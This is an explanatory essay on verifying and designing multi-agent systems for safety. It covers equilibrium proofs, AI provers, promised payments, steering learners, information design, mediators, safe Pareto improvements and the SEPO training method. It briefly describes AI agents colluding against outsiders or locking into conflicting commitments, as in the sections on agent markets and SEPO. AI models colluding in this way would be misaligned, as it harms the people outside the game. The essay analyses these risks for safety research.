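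For example, suppose that a share *x* of drivers uses a road that takes 10 + 20*x* minutes, and the rest use one that takes 20 + 10(1 − *x*) minutes. Each road slows down as it fills, so the potential is strictly concave and there is only one equilibrium. The two times are equal there, with two thirds of drivers on the first road and every trip taking 23 minutes 20 seconds. The verifier has to check the harm only at that equilibrium.

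Koessler and colleagues' result also holds for any private signals people receive. A faulty navigation service could still change where drivers go, but each set of signals would have only one outcome to check. In the bridge case, by contrast, signals added new equilibria.

The result requires that an option get worse as more people choose it. Koessler and colleagues describe a platform that becomes more valuable as people join, until half the population is on it, and less valuable after that. The game has a potential, but the potential is not concave, and there are three equilibria, in which nobody, a quarter or three quarters of the population joins. In a bank run, too, each withdrawal gives other depositors more reason to withdraw, so developers would have to treat it as a game of strategic complements instead.

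### Finding a proof and checking it

People can trust a proof that they couldn't have found themselves. It takes only a few lines to prove that the cars on the bridge meet on at most a third of trips, even in the worst correlated equilibrium, and linear programming always produces such a proof along with its answer. For harder games, developers could have an untrusted AI system search for the proof, as proponents of guaranteed safe AI suggest.

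AI systems have become very good at this kind of search. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), the model Claude worked largely autonomously and wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate results. Andrew Wiles's original proof was 129 pages long, and mathematicians took months to verify it.

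In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in formal methods, applied the same ability to ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Such proofs used to take experts years. These total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), which a computer can check even though no person could read them all.

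An AI prover could help developers by searching for harmful equilibria, since finding one would show that the policy is not safe at every equilibrium. It could also detect that a game has strategic complements or a concave potential and use that to prove a bound for any number of players at once, whereas a general-purpose verifier would check cases one by one.

But better provers don't remove the worst-case hardness, because some safe policies may have no short proof. If every safe policy in a coNP-complete class had one, NP would equal coNP, which most computer scientists doubt. If two players have fifty actions each, a proof with a separate line for every pair of action subsets they might use would need more than 10³⁰ lines, far more than 180 million.

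When players must keep a balance above zero, any fixed, reliable system of proof rules leaves some safe policies without a proof. If every safe policy had one, a computer could search through all possible proofs and look for harmful equilibria at the same time, and one of the two searches would always succeed. That would solve a problem that Brice and colleagues proved undecidable.

A prover also can't tell whether the model is right. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the October proofs cover particular test programs, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a model of the processor and operating system. Engineers have the software's exact code and detailed specifications for the processor, but they have only estimates of what savers in the pool want. An AI system could prove in seconds that nobody leaves at a fee of 6, but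 the proof would be no help if a rival fund had offered both savers a bet on the pool's failure.

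## Cooperative AI and mechanism design as alternatives

A prover can only check whether the game that developers wrote down is safe. If the check fails, they can reject the policy or change the game until the harmful equilibria disappear or do less damage. *Mechanism design*, the branch of economics that includes full implementation, studies how to choose the rules of a game. *Cooperative AI*, a younger field, studies how AI agents with different goals can reach outcomes that suit all of them.

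The savings pool already involves some mechanism design, because the exit fee changes the game. But a fee requires the power to take people's money, and many designers don't have that power.

### Promises that cost nothing if they work

*K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) studies someone who can influence a game's players only by promising them payments that depend on what they do. This person can't change the rules, forbid any action or fine anybody.

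Suppose Ann and Ben each choose between a fast service provider and a slow one. Someone who uses the fast provider alone gets 6, and someone who uses the slow one alone gets 4. If they choose the same provider, each gets half as much. An outsider who wants them to choose different providers promises Ann 10 if both choose the fast one, and promises Ben 10 if both choose the slow one. Ann now does best with the fast provider whatever Ben does, since she gets 13 instead of 4 if he chooses it too, and 6 instead of 2 if he doesn't. Ben does best with the slow provider whatever Ann does, since he gets 4 instead of 3 if she chooses the fast one, and 12 instead of 6 if she chooses the slow one. They therefore choose different providers, and the outsider pays nothing.

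The *k* in *k-implementation* is the most that the outsider has to pay when nobody uses a dominated action. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the price of an outcome is the sum, over all players, of the most that each could gain by deviating alone. The price is zero exactly when the outcome is a Nash equilibrium. An outsider whose promises people believe can therefore pick one equilibrium and, without paying anything, make it the only outcome in which nobody uses a dominated action.

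On the bridge, the outsider could promise the northbound driver 3 if both drivers go, and the southbound driver 3 if both wait. The northbound driver then does best by going and the southbound driver by waiting, whatever the other does. This cuts the worst-case chance that the cars meet from 25 per cent to zero. The backer used the same tool in promising 6 to any saver left behind in the savings pool.

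The rival fund did too, and the formula gives a price of 2, the same amount the fund had to pay for a run when the fee was 6.

The outsider has to see what each player did, and people have to believe the promise. Free promises are also generally impossible when people have private information. For example, if each saver has an independent 10 per cent chance of needing their money early, exactly one saver leaves in 18 per cent of periods, and the backer pays an average of about 1.1 per period.

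### Steering people who learn by trial and error

In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) ask whether a mediator can lead players to a chosen equilibrium if the players learn from experience instead of working out their best action. They assume only that each player's average regret shrinks towards zero, so the players' behaviour doesn't have to converge.

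Their mediator pays a small bonus for the target action and compensates players who took it when others didn't. In the savings pool with no fee, it could pay each saver who waits a bonus of 0.1, plus 5 if the other leaves. Waiting then beats leaving by at least 0.1, so a saver adds at least 0.1 to their total regret each time they leave. If average regret is 0.01 per period, each saver leaves in at most 10 per cent of periods, and the mediator pays each at most 0.1 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.6 per period on average.

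The mediator can use a smaller bonus over more periods. If average regret is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of periods, as it is under many learning methods, multiplying the number of periods by 10,000 reduces both limits to a tenth of their size.

The total payments keep growing, though, and Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove that no fixed budget is enough. Players can stay at a bad equilibrium in any round where the payments on offer leave it an equilibrium. In other rounds, they can switch to behaviour that earns them more than a set minimum in payments. Players who do this have little regret, and the mediator can afford only a limited number of those rounds.

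Steering is harder when players move in turn and the mediator sees only the moves they actually make. To reassure a player without also paying everyone at the good equilibrium, the mediator may have to pay in situations that rarely arise. Those payments must be large to have any effect, so steering can fail if the payment per round has a fixed limit.

The mediator in that work also has to know the players' payoffs. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) removes this requirement by having the mediator vary its payments and observe how people respond. Suppose one saver waits while the mediator offers the other increasing sums to leave. If the second saver starts leaving when the offer reaches about 2, waiting must be worth about 2 more to them than leaving. The mediator learns only the differences between payoffs, but players' choices depend only on those differences.

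Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, combine learning and steering in games with several stages, with a mediator that sees one outcome per round. They prove that average payments still shrink to zero, but the guaranteed rate is so slow that reducing the bound on payments to a tenth takes roughly 100 million times as many rounds. They also assume that players have low regret separately in each context the mediator sets up, a stronger assumption than low regret overall. Their experiments use a coordination game and a simplified form of poker, both played by learning programs.

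To learn what one saver in the savings pool prefers during a run, the mediator has to pay the other saver to leave, and the pool fails whenever the first saver leaves too. Steering also bounds only the average over many periods, so it guarantees little about the first week.

### Choosing what people know

*Information design* studies what designers should reveal when they can't pay people but can control what people find out. A cautious designer assumes that people will settle on the worst equilibrium that the information allows, and an all-equilibria guarantee must also hold at the worst equilibrium.

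In *Informational Puts*, Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui (2023) consider many people who each choose between two actions and get only occasional chances to switch. For example, bank depositors whose contracts expire on different dates choose whether to stay or withdraw. Staying becomes more attractive as more depositors stay, and nobody knows how sound the bank is.

The designer says nothing unless too many people leave. It then publishes the result of a test that will probably raise confidence slightly but has a small chance of lowering it by more. For example, if people think the bank is sound with probability 60 per cent, the test might raise this to 61 per cent ten times in eleven and lower it to 50 per cent otherwise. An honest test can't raise confidence on average, so the likely small rise must be offset by a rare larger fall.

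The argument that this prevents a run starts from the level of confidence at which people would stay whatever others did. If confidence is just below that level, a depositor who is thinking of leaving knows that if others leave, the test will probably lift confidence past it and everyone will then stay. So the depositor stays too. If confidence is a little lower, the test will probably lift it to the level just considered, where people stay, so the same reasoning applies. Koh and colleagues show that this argument holds at every level of confidence at which staying is not a dominated action.

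They prove that the worst equilibrium is then as good as the best one, or as close to it as the designer likes. If people did start to leave, the designer would want to publish the test, so this threat avoids Cochrane's objection to threats that nobody would carry out. But the result requires some chance that the bank is sound enough that staying is best whatever others do. It also relies on people switching at different times. The two savers in the pool decide at the same moment, so a designer would have no time to publish anything.

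Private advice can improve on public information, but people may ignore it. Koessler and colleagues show this with an example in which people choose whether to join a platform. Staying out gives a payoff of 1, while joining gives 2 if half the population joins and 0 if nobody else does. A third of the time, the designer privately tells everyone to stay out. Otherwise, it tells a random half to join and the rest to stay out. People told to join get 2. People told to stay out can't tell which case they are in and would average 1 by joining, so they have no reason to disobey. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. However, if nobody expects others to follow the advice, nobody joins, and this is also an equilibrium.

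Koessler and colleagues prove that, in congestion games with a strictly concave potential, if advice can support an outcome at one equilibrium, then some set of recommendations will produce that outcome, at least approximately, at every equilibrium.

### Mediators and contracts

Cooperative AI often starts from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Cooperating is a dominated action, so both defect.

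A *mediator* in this setting is a public program to which players may delegate their decision. It cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. If both delegate, each gets 2, and a player who defected instead would get 1, so both delegating is an equilibrium. Both defecting is also an equilibrium, because a player who switched to delegating would still get 1.

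A *contract* can do more. Suppose the players agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator will pay the cooperator 1.5. Against a cooperator, cooperating then yields 2 and defecting yields 1.5. Against a defector, cooperating yields 1.5 and defecting yields 1, so both players cooperate. But if the contract takes effect only when both sign, both refusing to sign is an equilibrium, since neither can bring it into force alone.

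*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested mediators, contracts, repeated play and reputations on six language models in four games of this kind. Without a mechanism, the models consistently defected. Contracts and mediators were the most effective at getting capable models to cooperate, while cooperation based on repeated play fell sharply when the models kept changing partners. The mechanisms worked better in a simulated population where successful models spread.

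The theorem behind these tests is weaker than a safety proof, which must cover every equilibrium. For any outcome that every player prefers to some equilibrium of the original game, the theorem shows only that each mechanism has at least one equilibrium with the same payoffs. The evidence that AI models tend to find the good equilibria therefore comes from the experiments, which involved no human players.

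### Improvements that hold whichever equilibrium people play

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on which equilibrium is chosen. A *Pareto improvement* is a change that leaves nobody worse off. It is *safe* if this holds however people would have played the original game.

In their example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each appoints a commission to decide what to do. If both demand the desert and send armies, they go to war and each gets −3. If one demands it and the other only defends its borders, the first gets 2 and the second gets 0. If both only defend their borders, each gets 1. Sending no army is a dominated action, because an armed neighbour would invade.

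The countries publicly instruct their commissions to leave the armies at home, on condition that the other country does the same. They also tell the commissions to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were worth −3. The commissions now face a game with the same payoffs as before, so they should play it the same way. But an unarmed clash really gives each country 1, so both get 1 instead of −3 whenever there would have been a war, and the same as before in every other case.

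This argument assumes that the commissions never use dominated actions and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. It does not require predicting what they will demand.

A similar arrangement on the bridge shows why such a relative promise can hold when an absolute cap fails. Suppose both drivers leave the decision to AI agents that act only on scores taken from the original payoff table. Developers add a device that, half the time, stops one of the cars at random when both agents choose to go. The agents still score 0 whenever both choose to go, even when the device works, so they have no reason to change their behaviour. The cars therefore meet half as often as they would without the device, and the passengers are never worse off on average.

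In the worst equilibrium, the device cuts the share of trips on which the cars meet from 25 per cent to 12.5 per cent. Under a cap of 10 per cent, the bridge fails an all-equilibria check with or without the device, but the relative promise still shows developers that the device helps. The promise also covers behaviour outside the equilibrium set. If the agents have learned opposite customs and both always go, the cars meet half the time instead of every time.

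This works only if the agents' scores ignore the device. If the scores instead reflected what really happens to the passengers, each agent would score 1.25 when both go. In the random equilibrium, each would then go about 73 per cent of the time, and the cars would meet on about 26.4 per cent of trips, so the device would have made the bridge slightly more dangerous.

A guarantee for the players also doesn't protect anyone else. For example, colluding sellers could all gain from a change that makes customers worse off. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) generalises this kind of guarantee to other ways of ranking outcomes, for someone who chooses which game others will play. A regulator could therefore look for changes that never increase harm to the public.

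Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, find more safe Pareto improvements by letting players make payments. In one version, two players in a game of Chicken agree to swerve whatever happens. They then choose "dare" or "swerve" on paper and use payments to give each other the payoffs those choices would have brought. If both choose "dare", each should end up with −9, the payoff from a crash. Since swerving actually gives them 3 each, each pays 12 to an outside investor, who buys the right to this money in advance. If the investor expects each player to choose "dare" one time in six, the right is worth 24/36, or about 0.67. The players split the price, so both are better off than in the original game, whatever they choose on paper.

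The investor profits when both players dare, much as the rival fund profits when the savings pool fails. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore assume that the investor can't influence the players. They also tested their other methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Allowing payments made safe improvements much more common than under earlier methods, but also tended to make it harder for players to agree on which one to adopt.

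All of these schemes need commitments that others can trust, but commitments can also cause conflict. For example, two AI agents might each commit to demanding 60 per cent of a resource before either sees the other's commitment.

### Proposals for large numbers of AI agents

In a 2025 report on the risks of many advanced AI systems interacting, Lewis Hammond and co-authors divide the failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The cars that meet on the bridge are an example of miscoordination, the fight over the desert is conflict, and the sellers who keep prices high are colluding.

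Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2025 that developers should deliberately design the markets in which AI agents trade and decide how closely to connect them to the human economy. In related work on what they call distributional safety, they argue that very general abilities might first appear in a network of agents rather than in a single system, and they suggest controlled markets with audits, reputations and human oversight. They don't prove that any particular market would be safe, but controlling entry could help with such a proof because developers would know who the players were.

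Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, change how developers train the agents. Their method, SEPO, gives an agent a reward of

*u* − *λₑe* − *λ꜀c* − *λₓx*,

where *u* is the agent's own payoff, *e* measures how much adversarial opponents gain at its expense, *c* measures collusion with willing partners, and *x* measures harm to others. The *λ* values set the size of each penalty. During training, the agent plays against separate groups of opponents to estimate these quantities.

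Two small language models trained on five kinds of two-player game showed mixed results. In a simplified form of poker, both models reached a point where adversarial opponents gained nothing against them. With further training, one model lost this robustness and ended up easier to exploit than it was before training on the games.

The best overall safety score came from one model in a negotiation game, where it rose from −0.32 to 2.19. But this score includes the agent's own payoff, which rose by 81 per cent. Harm to others fell only from 0.70 to 0.60, and the opponents' gain rose slightly, from 0.06 to 0.14.

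The method also gives no bound for opponents outside the training groups. Arumugam and colleagues say that *e* measures the advantage of the opponents they chose, not of the worst possible opponent. A low score is therefore a reason to try a policy, but it doesn't prove the policy safe.

### How the approaches compare

| Approach | What the designer controls | What the designer must know | Behaviour covered | What it promises | Evidence |
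|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-equilibria guarantee | The AI's policy | Players and payoffs | Every equilibrium | Harm stays under a cap | A proof for each policy |
| Promised payments | Payments to players | Payoffs, and what each player did | Anything except dominated actions | A chosen outcome at a known price | Proved |
| Steering | Payments and advice | Payoffs, or a way to learn them | Learning with shrinking regret | Average play approaches a target | Proved, and tested on learning programs |
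| Informational puts | Public information | How payoffs depend on the unknown facts | Every equilibrium | The worst equilibrium is about as good as the best | Proved |
| Mediators and contracts | Optional programs and agreements | Payoffs | At least one equilibrium | A better outcome becomes possible | Proved, and tested on AI models |
| Safe Pareto improvements | Agents' instructions, or how choices lead to outcomes | Which games have the same structure | Any play that is the same in both games | No player is worse off than before | Proved, and tested on random games |
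| SEPO | The AI's training | A sample of opponents | Opponents like those in the sample | No bound | Tested on two small models |
| Designed agent markets | Rules of the market | Depends on the rules | Depends on the rules | No bound yet | Proposed |

Only the all-equilibria guarantee includes an absolute limit on harm in its definition. Promised payments can also provide such a limit if the chosen outcome is harmless. Safe Pareto improvements need the least information about how people will play, but developers can't use them to determine whether a system is safe enough to release.

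### Who controls the game

Designers rarely control everything that matters. Monderer and Tennenholtz start from this problem, noting that a network manager can't rewrite the protocols everyone uses. A designer needs less control to promise payments, but anyone with money can do the same. A backer who promises to pay savers for waiting may face a rival who promises them more for withdrawing.

People can also refuse to take part. Suppose again that each saver has an independent 10 per cent chance of needing their money early, and otherwise waits. Joining the savings pool is then worth about 8.3 with an exit fee of 6, and about 9.4 with no fee and a backer who promises 6 to anyone left behind. If an ordinary bank account is worth 9, people will join the pool with the backer but not the pool with the fee. The proof that the fee is safe would still be correct, but nobody would be in the pool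 to benefit, and some savers might put their money somewhere riskier.

Even when people take part, they may not accept the designer's right to decide for them. Under the promises on the bridge, the northbound driver gets 3 and the southbound driver gets 2 on every trip, although the reverse would be just as safe. An alternating traffic light would be fairer. With an informational put, the silence that helps prevent a run also keeps depositors from learning anything new about their bank unless they start to leave.

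Safe Pareto improvements avoid part of this objection because every player has a reason to agree to them. But the players' agreement doesn't show that the result is acceptable for people outside the game. For example, sellers could all willingly use the same mediators and contracts to run a cartel that harms buyers.

### Using design and verification together

Developers can design games that are easy to check, and use a failed check to see what to change. Suppose the savings pool opens once, with no fee. The verifier finds an equilibrium in which both savers leave. The developers then add the backer's promise of 6, which makes leaving a dominated action, and the proof succeeds.

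If the same savers return every period, the verifier finds new harmful equilibria. When the pool fails in a share *x* of periods and both savers wait in the rest, each averages 10 − 5*x* per period. Savers can guarantee themselves 6 by always waiting, so patient savers may accept failures in up to 80 per cent of periods.

The designers can respond by raising the promise to 9.5. Savers will then accept no average below 9.5, so *x* can't exceed 10 per cent, and the pool meets its cap. Periods when only one saver leaves don't raise this limit, because they bring the two savers 17.5 in total instead of 20. With the fee alone, the designers would have needed to charge 95.

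The promise also has an upper limit. If it were above 12, the two savers would together get more than 20 whenever one left, so they could take turns leaving at the backer's expense. The verifier therefore has to recheck the whole modified game after each change, with the promise as part of *p*. It also has to check that the backer can pay, which in this pool means having 9.5 available in every period.

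Training methods such as SEPO can suggest policies for the verifier to check against a range of opponents, including ones the agent never met in training. If no affordable change brings harm under the cap, developers can still look for a safe improvement, like the device on the bridge, but they can't claim that the result meets the specification.

A higher promise, like a higher fee, makes sabotage more expensive. If the pool opens only once, a run costs a rival about 2 when the backer promises 6 and about 9 when the backer promises 9.5.
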